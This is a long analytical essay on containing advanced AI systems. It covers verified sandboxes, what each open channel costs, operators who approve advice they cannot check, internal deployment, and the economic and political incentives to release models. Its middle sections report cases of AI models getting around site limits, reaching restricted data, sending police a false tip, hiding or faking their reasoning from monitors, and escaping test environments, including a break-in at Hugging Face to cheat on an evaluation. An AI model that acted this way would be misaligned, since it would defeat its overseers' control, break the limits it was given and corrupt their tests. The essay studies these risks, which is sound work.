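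These methods could make a box much stronger. A contained system might escape through a memory error in the software around it, and a proof can rule out such errors in the parts it covers. The operators don't have to be able to find the proof themselves, or trust the system that found it, because a simple program can check each step. But they must still make sure that the proof establishes the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make.

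The assumptions in Anthropic's project were fairly narrow. The proofs cover 239 entry points in programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. They don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) gives an example of bugs outside such limits, found by fuzz-testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. According to the results quoted in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026), the verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, but the test found two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover. One was a memory error in the supporting software that the verified code relied on.

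Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Its developers tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, takes about 17 seconds, but producing replies with proofs takes roughly 72 times as much computing as normal. An operator could use such a proof to detect that someone had swapped the model or altered its output, but a reply with a valid proof could still be harmful. To prove that a system's advice would never harm anyone, someone would first have to define harm mathematically and model how people would act on the advice.

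## What containment costs, and why internal use is only part of it

Proofs can remove flaws from a system's containment, but the operators still have to decide which channels to leave open. Every channel that makes the system more useful also gives it another way to affect the world. Containment therefore means giving up whatever the operators could have gained from the channels they close. They give up more as the system improves, because a better system could do more with each channel.

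### One channel at a time

Suppose a drug company has a capable research system and 1,024 candidate compounds, but can afford to test only one in the laboratory. At first the system is allowed to answer only yes or no. The chemists ask whether the best candidate is in the first half of the list, then repeat the question for whichever half the system picks, and after ten answers they have a single compound. At worst, the system will pick the worst compound on a list the chemists wrote, and they can remove anything dangerous beforehand. But it can't tell them that the best compound isn't on the list, or that they have misunderstood the disease.

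If the company let it write reports, the system could tell the chemists both things, propose new compounds and explain its reasons. But nobody would have approved the possible answers in advance, so the chemists would have to judge each report after it arrived. If one report takes a chemist two days to check and the system writes 50 a day, the company needs 100 chemists who do nothing else. With fewer chemists, the company could ask for fewer reports, which would leave some of the system's capacity unused, or skim most of them, which would weaken the check.

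Next the company lets the system run code. The system can then simulate how a compound behaves, find its mistake and try again hundreds of times overnight. The company would lose most of that gain if a chemist had to approve each run, so the programs run before anyone reads them, and the company relies on the surrounding software to block anything they shouldn't do. Verified software helps most here. If something goes wrong, the damage is on machines the company owns and can wipe.

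With internet access, the system can read the latest papers, use other laboratories' online analysis tools, and order materials. It can also affect people outside the company who never agreed to take part, and their computers. The company can't repair flaws in those computers or restore them afterwards. Even reading a web page sends information out, because each request is a message to someone else's computer.

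Good engineering can reduce how much usefulness is lost to containment. The company could copy millions of papers onto its own disks, so the system could read most of what it would look up online without a live connection. A clerk could place orders for it. But some tasks have no such substitute, and any useful channel must be able to affect something outside the system.

The gains from a new channel also appear within days, while the risk stays invisible until something goes wrong. If internet access carried a 5% chance of disaster each year, the company would have a 95% chance of a first year without one, and its managers might well take that year as evidence that they could safely open the next channel.

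### Confined but in control

Operators can also lose control of their own decisions even if the AI stays contained. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala describes three ways an AI could come to act autonomously: it escapes, people release it, or it stays contained but ends up effectively in control. In the last case, people still formally approve each decision, but they lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to check the AI's advice.

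Sotala draws on two earlier works to explain how this might happen. Friedman and Kahn (1992) suggest that once a system has a reputation for being right, people may start to act on its recommendations automatically, and it becomes harder for anyone to challenge them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) observe that officials often follow procedure to the letter to avoid blame for the result, and following an AI's recommendations would protect them even better. A manager at the drug company may approve a recommendation that looks wrong because, if it fails, the manager can point to the system's record, whereas there would be no such excuse for overruling the system and failing.

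Sotala also cites robots that detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. The argument is that soldiers who trust the robot enough are in a sense carrying out its orders, and arming it would only remove the formality of a human pulling the trigger. That seems hasty, because following advice, even every time, isn't enough to put the adviser in control. The soldiers already want to shoot snipers, and the robot shows them where the snipers are. Similarly, a driver who follows a satellite navigation system is still in control of the car.

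Counting how often people reject a system's advice doesn't help an operator much in telling whether the system is advising them or controlling them. Suppose 2% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and a careful committee catches four out of five of the wrong ones without rejecting any good ones. It will accept about 98 out of 100 recommendations, while a committee that approves everything will accept all 100. The difference is too small to rely on, because the careful committee will reject nothing in about a fifth of batches that size.

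Planting errors works better. If the operators add 50 wrong recommendations to the real ones, the careful committee should catch about 40 and the other should catch none. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. But people can plant only errors they can think of. A committee that passes is reading the advice and can catch mistakes of that difficulty, but a system more capable than the committee may make mistakes that none of its members would recognise.

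Another test is what would happen if the operators rejected the system's advice. If they could do the work another way within days, and whoever refused would keep their job, they are still taking advice. But if refusing would halt the business, they have a formal right to refuse that they mostly can't use.

People sometimes follow advice they can't check and still keep control. A patient can't verify a surgeon's judgement, but can ask a second surgeon, and courts and a licensing board can hold the first one accountable. Drexler's proposal to have different AI systems check each other would give operators something like the second surgeon, but operators would still need some reason to think the systems don't share the same mistake.

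This could happen even if the system does not seek power. If a company does whatever the system recommends, an unnoticed error in the training data could steer the company just as a hidden plan could.

### What "internal" leaves open

Some people at AI companies propose keeping the most dangerous models for internal use. This limits who may use a model, but not what the model can reach. The drug company's system could be internal and still have full internet access.

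AI companies use unreleased models for real work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic's staff still used the model heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps by itself.

By November, according to Mills, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some thought they should stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

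The sources were anonymous, and without the test results, outsiders can't tell how strong the barriers were or how often they failed. Mills also noted that the internal models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. Sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors. If so, operators can't rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch it turning against them.

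Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges that misalignment Anthropic knows about, or that appears only in certain situations, is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use compared with internal use. This is plausible because a model inside the company may work on the company's code and on data for the next model, while a customer's copy normally can't access either.

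Deliberate misuse by people, by contrast, is probably a greater risk with public release than with internal use, because the public includes far more criminals than the staff does. Keeping a model internal therefore protects well against customers who would misuse it, but much less well against the model's own behaviour. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, one option under consideration is to give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics, without the models' full capabilities. That would recover some of the lost value, but each product would be another channel between the model and the outside world.

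### Real websites, real police

In October, Anthropic published examples of internal work affecting outsiders. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, reached restricted data, and got around limits on a web tool. Some of the sites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

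Anthropic described most of this behaviour as persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. When a model couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. It didn't need a grievance or a secret plan. This makes the problem easier to address, because engineers can change training that rewards such workarounds. But persistence is also much of what makes a model useful for long tasks, so they have to reduce it where a model meets certain restrictions and preserve it elsewhere.

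One of the cases involved no workaround. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam. Search Engine Journal reported that Anthropic found the submission on September 28, 72 days later, and that the police called the delay unacceptable.

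The ten-week delay in finding the false police report is more worrying for containment than the report itself. Chalmers's plan to relax the barriers in stages works only if people notice what the system does at each stage. An operator this slow could open several more channels before it found the problem.

Anthropic responded by restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It stopped running some public evaluations and moved others offline. Containment therefore limited what Anthropic could learn about its models. An offline test can show whether a model solves a problem, but it is a poorer guide to how the model behaves on the live internet, the behaviour that had caused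 the trouble.

According to The Tribune, Anthropic also tested new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe actions, and the tools stopped all of the reported cases. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. A better test would use cases the tools' designers had never seen.

### Models that got out

Anthropic has also tested containment by asking a model to defeat it. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, researchers asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to leave a secure test environment and message Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company. Bowman received the email, though the researchers had not expected the attempt to succeed. Because they had asked for the attempt, the test doesn't show whether the model would have tried unasked. It is evidence about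 the other part of the risk, the chance that an attempt would succeed.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* recounts that in July 2026, two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody had asked them to leave. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the models acted of their own volition, but still finds reason for concern. Containment can fail either way, because the pursuit of a better test result was enough to lead these models out of the test environment.

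The incident is weaker evidence about systems beyond human ability. People regularly break into companies' computers, so a break-in doesn't require superhuman skill. If models at this level can get past a set of barriers, a much more capable system could presumably get past them more easily. But we can't infer how such a system would fare against stronger containment, such as verified software and no network connection. We also can't calculate a failure rate from a single incident without knowing how many comparable tests ended without one.

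Volume is also a problem. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cited a researcher who concluded from the Hugging Face case that AI agents generate too much activity for people to realistically monitor without more AI. If a company runs 1,000 copies of a model and each takes one action every ten seconds, they take 8.64 million actions a day. A person who spends five seconds on each action can review 5,760 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need 1,500 reviewers.

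In practice, other AI systems have to do most of the watching, and the staff see what those systems flag. The staff then rely on AI advice about whether their containment is working, and have the same difficulty telling whether they are still in control. Planted errors can help here too. Operators can stage violations and count how many the monitors report, though again only the kinds of violation they can imagine.

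### Why METR thought the risk was low

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted the claim as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

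Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers could find weaknesses in the company's argument but had little chance to discover facts that the company had missed or left out.

The reviewers agreed mainly because they judged the model too weak to cause a catastrophe. Such a model is safe whatever its aims and however poor its containment, but that protection disappears as models improve, so the review gives little reassurance about a system more capable than its operators. If the reviewers had agreed mainly because of Anthropic's safeguards, their conclusion might also have applied to somewhat stronger models.

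Internal use may also bring such a system closer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A METR report published the same day estimated that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) noted that this estimate rests on scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

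thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a related figure from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who says that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this ordinary business. The figure alone doesn't settle whether Claude is advising the staff or deciding for them, which depends on how well they check its work and whether they could manage without it.

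A model that never leaves the company can thus still affect how soon its successor arrives and how that successor behaves. Anthropic has accepted part of this point. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Faster development also leaves less time for checking. If a company goes from training a new model every 12 months to every six, a three-month safety review takes up half the interval instead of a quarter.

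## Why an owner releases a system it could keep contained

Containment also depends on the owner wanting it. Engineers can design a box to withstand an AI system or a careless guard, but they can't design one to stop an owner who is entitled to open it. Sotala made this point in 2016, and added that it may be of limited benefit for one cautious group to build a system and contain it, because another group can later build one and deliberately release it.

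### Reasons to let it go

Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* lists five kinds of reason for releasing a system: economic gain or competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, ethical or philosophical objections to confinement, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation.

The most familiar reason is economic. A business that lets an AI system do its purchasing can act faster and use more information than one whose manager approves each order, so its competitors feel pressure to do the same. The risk of an expensive malfunction deters some companies but not all. Sotala gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault. Although Knight bore the loss itself, other firms still trusted programs with enormous sums.

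Criminals might release a system because they want the harm it could do, or because they don't care about that harm. An extortion gang could give a stolen model unrestricted access to the internet and accept that it would do damage the gang never planned. A terrorist might want that damage, in which case the threat of a lawsuit would not deter them.

Somebody might also free a system for the system's own sake. Sotala cites Gunkel (2012), who raised the question of moral rights for machines. Sotala also suggests that designers might come to see a system as something like their child, even if they knew it could not suffer. A founder who felt this way might give the system money and let it choose its own projects.

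Owners can be confident in a system because they think it is too weak to do serious harm, as METR's reviewers thought of Anthropic's July models, or because they think its aims are good. Ordinary product launches depend on one or both of these beliefs. The beliefs may well be correct, but an owner who is wrong will release the system just as readily.

Miller (2012) pointed out that a desperate person, such as someone close to death or on the losing side of a war, might release a system they knew to be dangerous. Suppose a ruler expects a 95% chance of being killed if the war goes on as it is, and thinks releasing the system would cut this to 80%, including the chance that the system kills everyone. A ruler who cares mainly about surviving will release it.

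Only the criminal motive involves bad intent, so keeping bad people away from powerful systems would leave most of the problem unsolved. An owner can also have several motives at once. A company that stands to earn billions from a launch has a reason to find its own safety tests convincing, and its managers may never feel that they chose money over safety.

### The owner's share of the harm

The financial motive can be put as a calculation. Let *G* be what the owner expects to gain from a release, *p* the chance that the release causes a disaster, *H* the total harm the disaster would do, and *s* the fraction of that harm that would fall on the owner. An owner who cares only about money releases the system when

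*G* > *s* × *p* × *H*.

The problem is that *s* can be very small. Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to make $20 billion from releasing a system that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, which makes *s* at most 5%. The company therefore expects to gain at least $15 billion from the release. Even if customers gain another $40 billion beyond what they pay, everyone together is $40 billion worse off in expectation.

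Suppose six more months of safety work would halve the chance of disaster. Waiting would reduce the world's expected harm by $50 billion but the company's by only $2.5 billion. If the delay costs the company $4 billion in sales and its customers $8 billion in benefits, waiting is better overall, but the company does better by releasing now.

Stricter liability wouldn't deter the company in this example, because it already stands to lose everything. It works better for accidents that a company could pay for. Suppose releasing the system carries a 10% chance of causing $300 billion in damage. A company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage has an expected loss of $3 billion, so it would release the system for a gain of $20 billion. If courts would make it pay in full, its expected loss would be $30 billion, and it would not release the system.

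For larger harms, a government could require insurance, so that the owner pays for the risk in advance through premiums. This works only if insurers can pay the claims. In the document Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry.

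A poorer company has less to lose. If the company in the first example were worth $5 billion instead of $500 billion, its own expected loss would be $50 million. This fits Sotala's observation that the risks of autonomous AI limit how far established companies adopt it, but give start-ups an incentive to try it to overtake them.

Rivals also bear some of the harm from an accident. Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident at any leading AI developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An accident at Anthropic would presumably hurt its competitors in the same way, but a company counting only its own losses would ignore that harm.

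Investors can push a company toward release or toward caution. If releasing before a share sale would raise an extra $6 billion, the six-month delay costs the company $10 billion instead of $4 billion. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, which makes gambles attractive to them. But a pension fund that owns shares in every large company would lose heavily if one of them caused a disaster, so it has reason to want all of them to be cautious.

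The same arithmetic can make an owner too cautious. Customers often gain far more from a product than its maker can charge. A company that would earn $2 billion from releasing a system might refuse to release it if the expected loss were $5 billion, even though the public would have gained $40 billion.

The calculation also describes the worst harms poorly. Executives who believed that a release had a 1% chance of killing everyone would be risking their own lives and their families' lives, and many people would refuse that risk no matter how much they stood to gain. If they release the system anyway, they probably think the chance is much smaller. So when the possible harm is extinction, an owner's decision to release may be due more to an honest underestimate of *p* than to the small share of the harm it would bear.

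### What waiting costs Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue shows how large these sums have become. It rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

Most of this money comes from customers who pay by usage, while many of the computing costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slower growth than expected could leave the company short of cash and raise the risk of default. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s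 IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes another set of agreements, under which Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity arrived, which it expected in December.

The Tech Portal put Anthropic's total commitments to purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion. At that rate, it would take Anthropic 13 years to earn what it has promised to spend. It has to keep growing, and much of its growth comes from new models.

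But the pressure is less immediate than it looks from these figures. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it first sold shares to the public in November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the amount raised at $81.3 billion, the most in history. Anthropic itself received about $79.4 billion of that. Together with its existing cash and investments, this would cover the next year's commitments three times over, even if customers paid nothing. Holding back one model for a few months would slow Anthropic's growth somewhat, but it wouldn't threaten the company's survival.

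Public shareholders can't order a release either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to weigh its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Shareholders who dislike a delay can still sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

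On the day trading began, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The voting structure makes it possible to keep that promise, but it leaves the decision with founders who own a great deal of the stock. thezvi read the filing as playing down how much Anthropic would be willing to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about the risks to people other than investors. That is unsurprising in a document written for investors, but it means that the main public account of Anthropic's risks mostly covers the risks to its owners.

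### Power as well as money

A government may want a system that earns it no money. Armies gain from faster decisions, and intelligence agencies gain from a system that can read more than their analysts can. Sotala cites Wallach and Allen (2012) on the US military's aim of moving operators of robot weapons from "in the loop", where the robot needs an order before it takes possibly lethal action, to "on the loop", where they supervise and can step in. Human Rights Watch found in the same year that operators of some missile-defence systems already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. An army that takes the human out of that decision has released the system further, even though the system has no more users.

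The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about limits of this kind. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that it began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that threatens the security of the military's equipment and systems.

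The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, since a supplier that can change a model's behavior could do so while soldiers depend on it. There is also a democratic argument for the government's position. Voters can remove the politicians who direct the army but not a company's directors, and it would be odd for a manufacturer to decide which lawful operations its country may carry out.

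Anthropic's defenders can reply that a supplier is normally free to choose what it sells, and that the Pentagon could have bought from another company without labeling Anthropic a threat. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. And if the law has not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, a use can be lawful even though most citizens would reject it.

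Judges have also disagreed. A federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

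The dispute shows that a state can make restraint more expensive for a company, whoever is right about the law, but not that the company must give in. Anthropic could afford to lose military business because its annualised revenue, according to Mint, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

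States also want to limit access. The same government issued the June order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. A state that wants power has reason to seek the fullest access for itself and the least for its rivals. It may even object to defensive uses. Mint pointed out that the US government has long hoarded undisclosed software flaws to use against adversaries, and that a project to find and fix such flaws could make many of its cyber-weapons useless.

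Companies seek influence too. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed an executive order on AI, and that it was drafting an industry standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A developer with a leading model gets invited to help write the rules, and people who want good rules may see that as a reason to stay in the lead.

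An owner may also release a system out of fear of concentrated power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) opposes restricting advanced AI to "the blessed few", arguing that a future controlled by a small unelected group would be bad even if people were rich. It accepts narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. Concentration of power is a serious objection to containment as a long-term policy, because only the holder of a contained system can use it. It is a weaker argument for releasing any particular system, since sharing a dangerous capability widely doesn't make it safe.

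### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic provides the best-documented recent case of an owner holding back a system and then releasing one like it. In March 2026, Fortune learned from leaked data that Anthropic had a new and more powerful model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the decision to the model's ability to surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

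Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair such flaws before attackers found them. Its 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It also said from the start that it wanted all its users to have models of this class once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

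InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit thread in which users asked whether the discussion was hype or marketing. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) supported the restriction. Mint noted that Anthropic would benefit if people thought its model was exceptionally powerful, but found the warning credible because companies such as Google, a direct competitor, had joined the project. The thousands of flaws are also better evidence than a company's general statement about danger, because the software's maintainers can check them.

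On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed a draft of its share-sale documents. The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations and reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet developed and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June, nine weeks after the original restriction, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and said that its safeguards were now robust enough.

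These safeguards are separate AI systems called classifiers, which check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When they detect one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a whole class of forbidden behaviour. They found none, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Selected partners got the less restricted Mythos 5.

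Anthropic said on 2 June that nobody had the necessary safeguards, and on 9 June that it had them. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic may have been finishing its tests that week, and it later said that it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research, told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Even so, the public has to take a lot on trust. The share-sale filing a week before launch gave Anthropic a financial reason to hurry, but nothing public shows that this reason was decisive.

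Within days, Amazon researchers reported a way around some of the safeguards, and on 12 June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both models. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws and that the technique exposed no ability unique to this class of model. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored public access on 1 July.

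The delay partly served its purpose. Defenders had nine weeks with the model before the public had anything similar, and they found a great many flaws. Anthropic also continued to show restraint by holding back the less restricted version. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. In October it set up three tiers of access for security professionals.

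Flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. Anthropic said in early June that the slow part was now checking, disclosing and repairing what the models found, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need such tools. About 200 organisations had them when Fable came out. Anthropic also expected many other companies to take 6 to 12 months to reach this level, so it might have given defenders more time by extending the delay. It ended the delay because it judged its filters ready, while the repairs were still going on.

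An owner can also loosen its classifiers over time without announcing a release. Fortune (2026) reported that some users found Fable's classifiers too strict, and that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic promised from the first day to reduce the number of harmless requests they blocked. That is sensible if the classifiers become more accurate, but if they only become more permissive, the public gradually gains access to what Anthropic withheld in April.

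Anthropic restricted Mythos because it feared what people would do with it. In Anthropic's tests, the model itself misbehaved little, about as much as Opus 4.8. The case is therefore better evidence about an owner releasing a dangerous tool than about one releasing a system it can't control.

### GPT-2, seven years earlier

Sceptics of the Mythos restriction repeatedly cited GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI finished in 2019 and at first declared too dangerous to release. Mint reported that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, had insisted that the world needed time to prepare. OpenAI published smaller versions first and the full model later that year. Developers have since released far more powerful models without the catastrophe some feared.

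In early 2019, the main worry about GPT-2 was that it could produce convincing fake text in bulk, and nobody knew how serious that would be. Publishing the model in stages was a low-risk way to find out. When little harm appeared, the case for containment weakened and OpenAI had a good reason to continue the release, so this was not simply a failed warning.

While GPT-2 was delayed, people could study the smaller versions and get used to the idea of machine-written text, but there was no list of faults to repair. Fable's delay, by contrast, gave engineers time to fix particular bugs. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, while Anthropic kept Fable's to itself and could still withdraw the model.

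Both cases ended in release within a year, but they may not be typical. The public mostly hears about a withheld model when its developer announces it, and a developer that plans a later release has more reason to announce. Companies may have permanently withheld other models without telling anyone. The GPT-2 warning may have done some lasting damage, because each time a predicted harm doesn't seem to occur, it becomes harder for a developer to win support for the next delay.

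### When holding back pays

Holding a system back is often at least as profitable for its owner as releasing it, contrary to the assumption behind the argument so far. The owner can charge more for restricted access, keep the system secret and make money by using it, or deny competitors a model to copy.

Anthropic set a higher price for restricted access to Mythos Preview than for public access to Fable. After their free credits ran out, Mythos partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable. Suppose a million output tokens cost $20 to produce (an invented figure). Anthropic would then make $105 on each million sold to a partner and $30 on each million sold to the public, so it would have to sell the public three and a half times as many output tokens to earn the same profit. If computing capacity is scarce, it makes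 sense to sell it to the customers who pay most.

But public demand can easily be more than three and a half times that of 200 organisations. In September Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year. Its fixed commitments also weaken the case for selling to a few. Once it owes $3.1 billion a month for computers whether or not anyone uses them, idle capacity earns nothing, so it has reason to fill the machines even at a lower price. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Fable was still Anthropic's most expensive general release, at double the price of its Opus models. The public launch let Anthropic charge more than it had for earlier general releases and sell to far more people than it could under restricted access.

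Secret use can be more profitable than any sale. A trading firm might earn $3 billion a year from a system that predicts prices. If it sold access, customers would pay perhaps $1 billion, and their trades would wipe out the advantage, so the firm would keep the system to itself. AI companies have a similar reason to use their best models on their own research, because reaching the next model sooner may be worth more than this year's subscriptions.

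Owners also hold back abilities that would help competitors. Fable's classifiers covered attempts at distillation, and *Behold Mythos!* describes limits on requests about building advanced AI. Anthropic justified the distillation filter as a safety measure, since a copy might have no safeguards. The filter also protects Anthropic's business, and a company is likely to keep a filter that serves both purposes.

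These are reasons to expect that owners will sometimes not release a powerful system to the public, but they are much weaker reasons to expect containment. An owner earns nothing from a system that nobody uses and still has to pay to guard it. The trading firm profits only if its system trades, which means giving it money and a connection to the markets. Glasswing's partners paid for a model that could work on their software. In each case the owner earns money by opening a channel, even if few people know about it. Secrecy also leaves fewer outsiders able to notice a mistake.

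High prices for restricted access also last only while the system is scarce. When several companies have comparable models, a partner paying $125 can buy from another company, and an owner that still restricts access loses the sale without preventing anyone from getting the capability.

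## Why rivals make restraint harder

An owner that holds a system back has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. Vinge thought this made restraint hopeless, for two reasons. First, he thought every advance in automation brings such a large advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He expected this to hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. Second, people might try building rules into a system's mind instead of confining it, but he thought that rules strict enough to work would leave the system clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

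Either claim could be true without the other. Rivals might race to build a system even if safety rules didn't reduce its ability, but they would have no reason to leave the rules out. And if only one company in the world could build the system, it could accept the loss even if the rules halved the system's ability.

### If one developer stops

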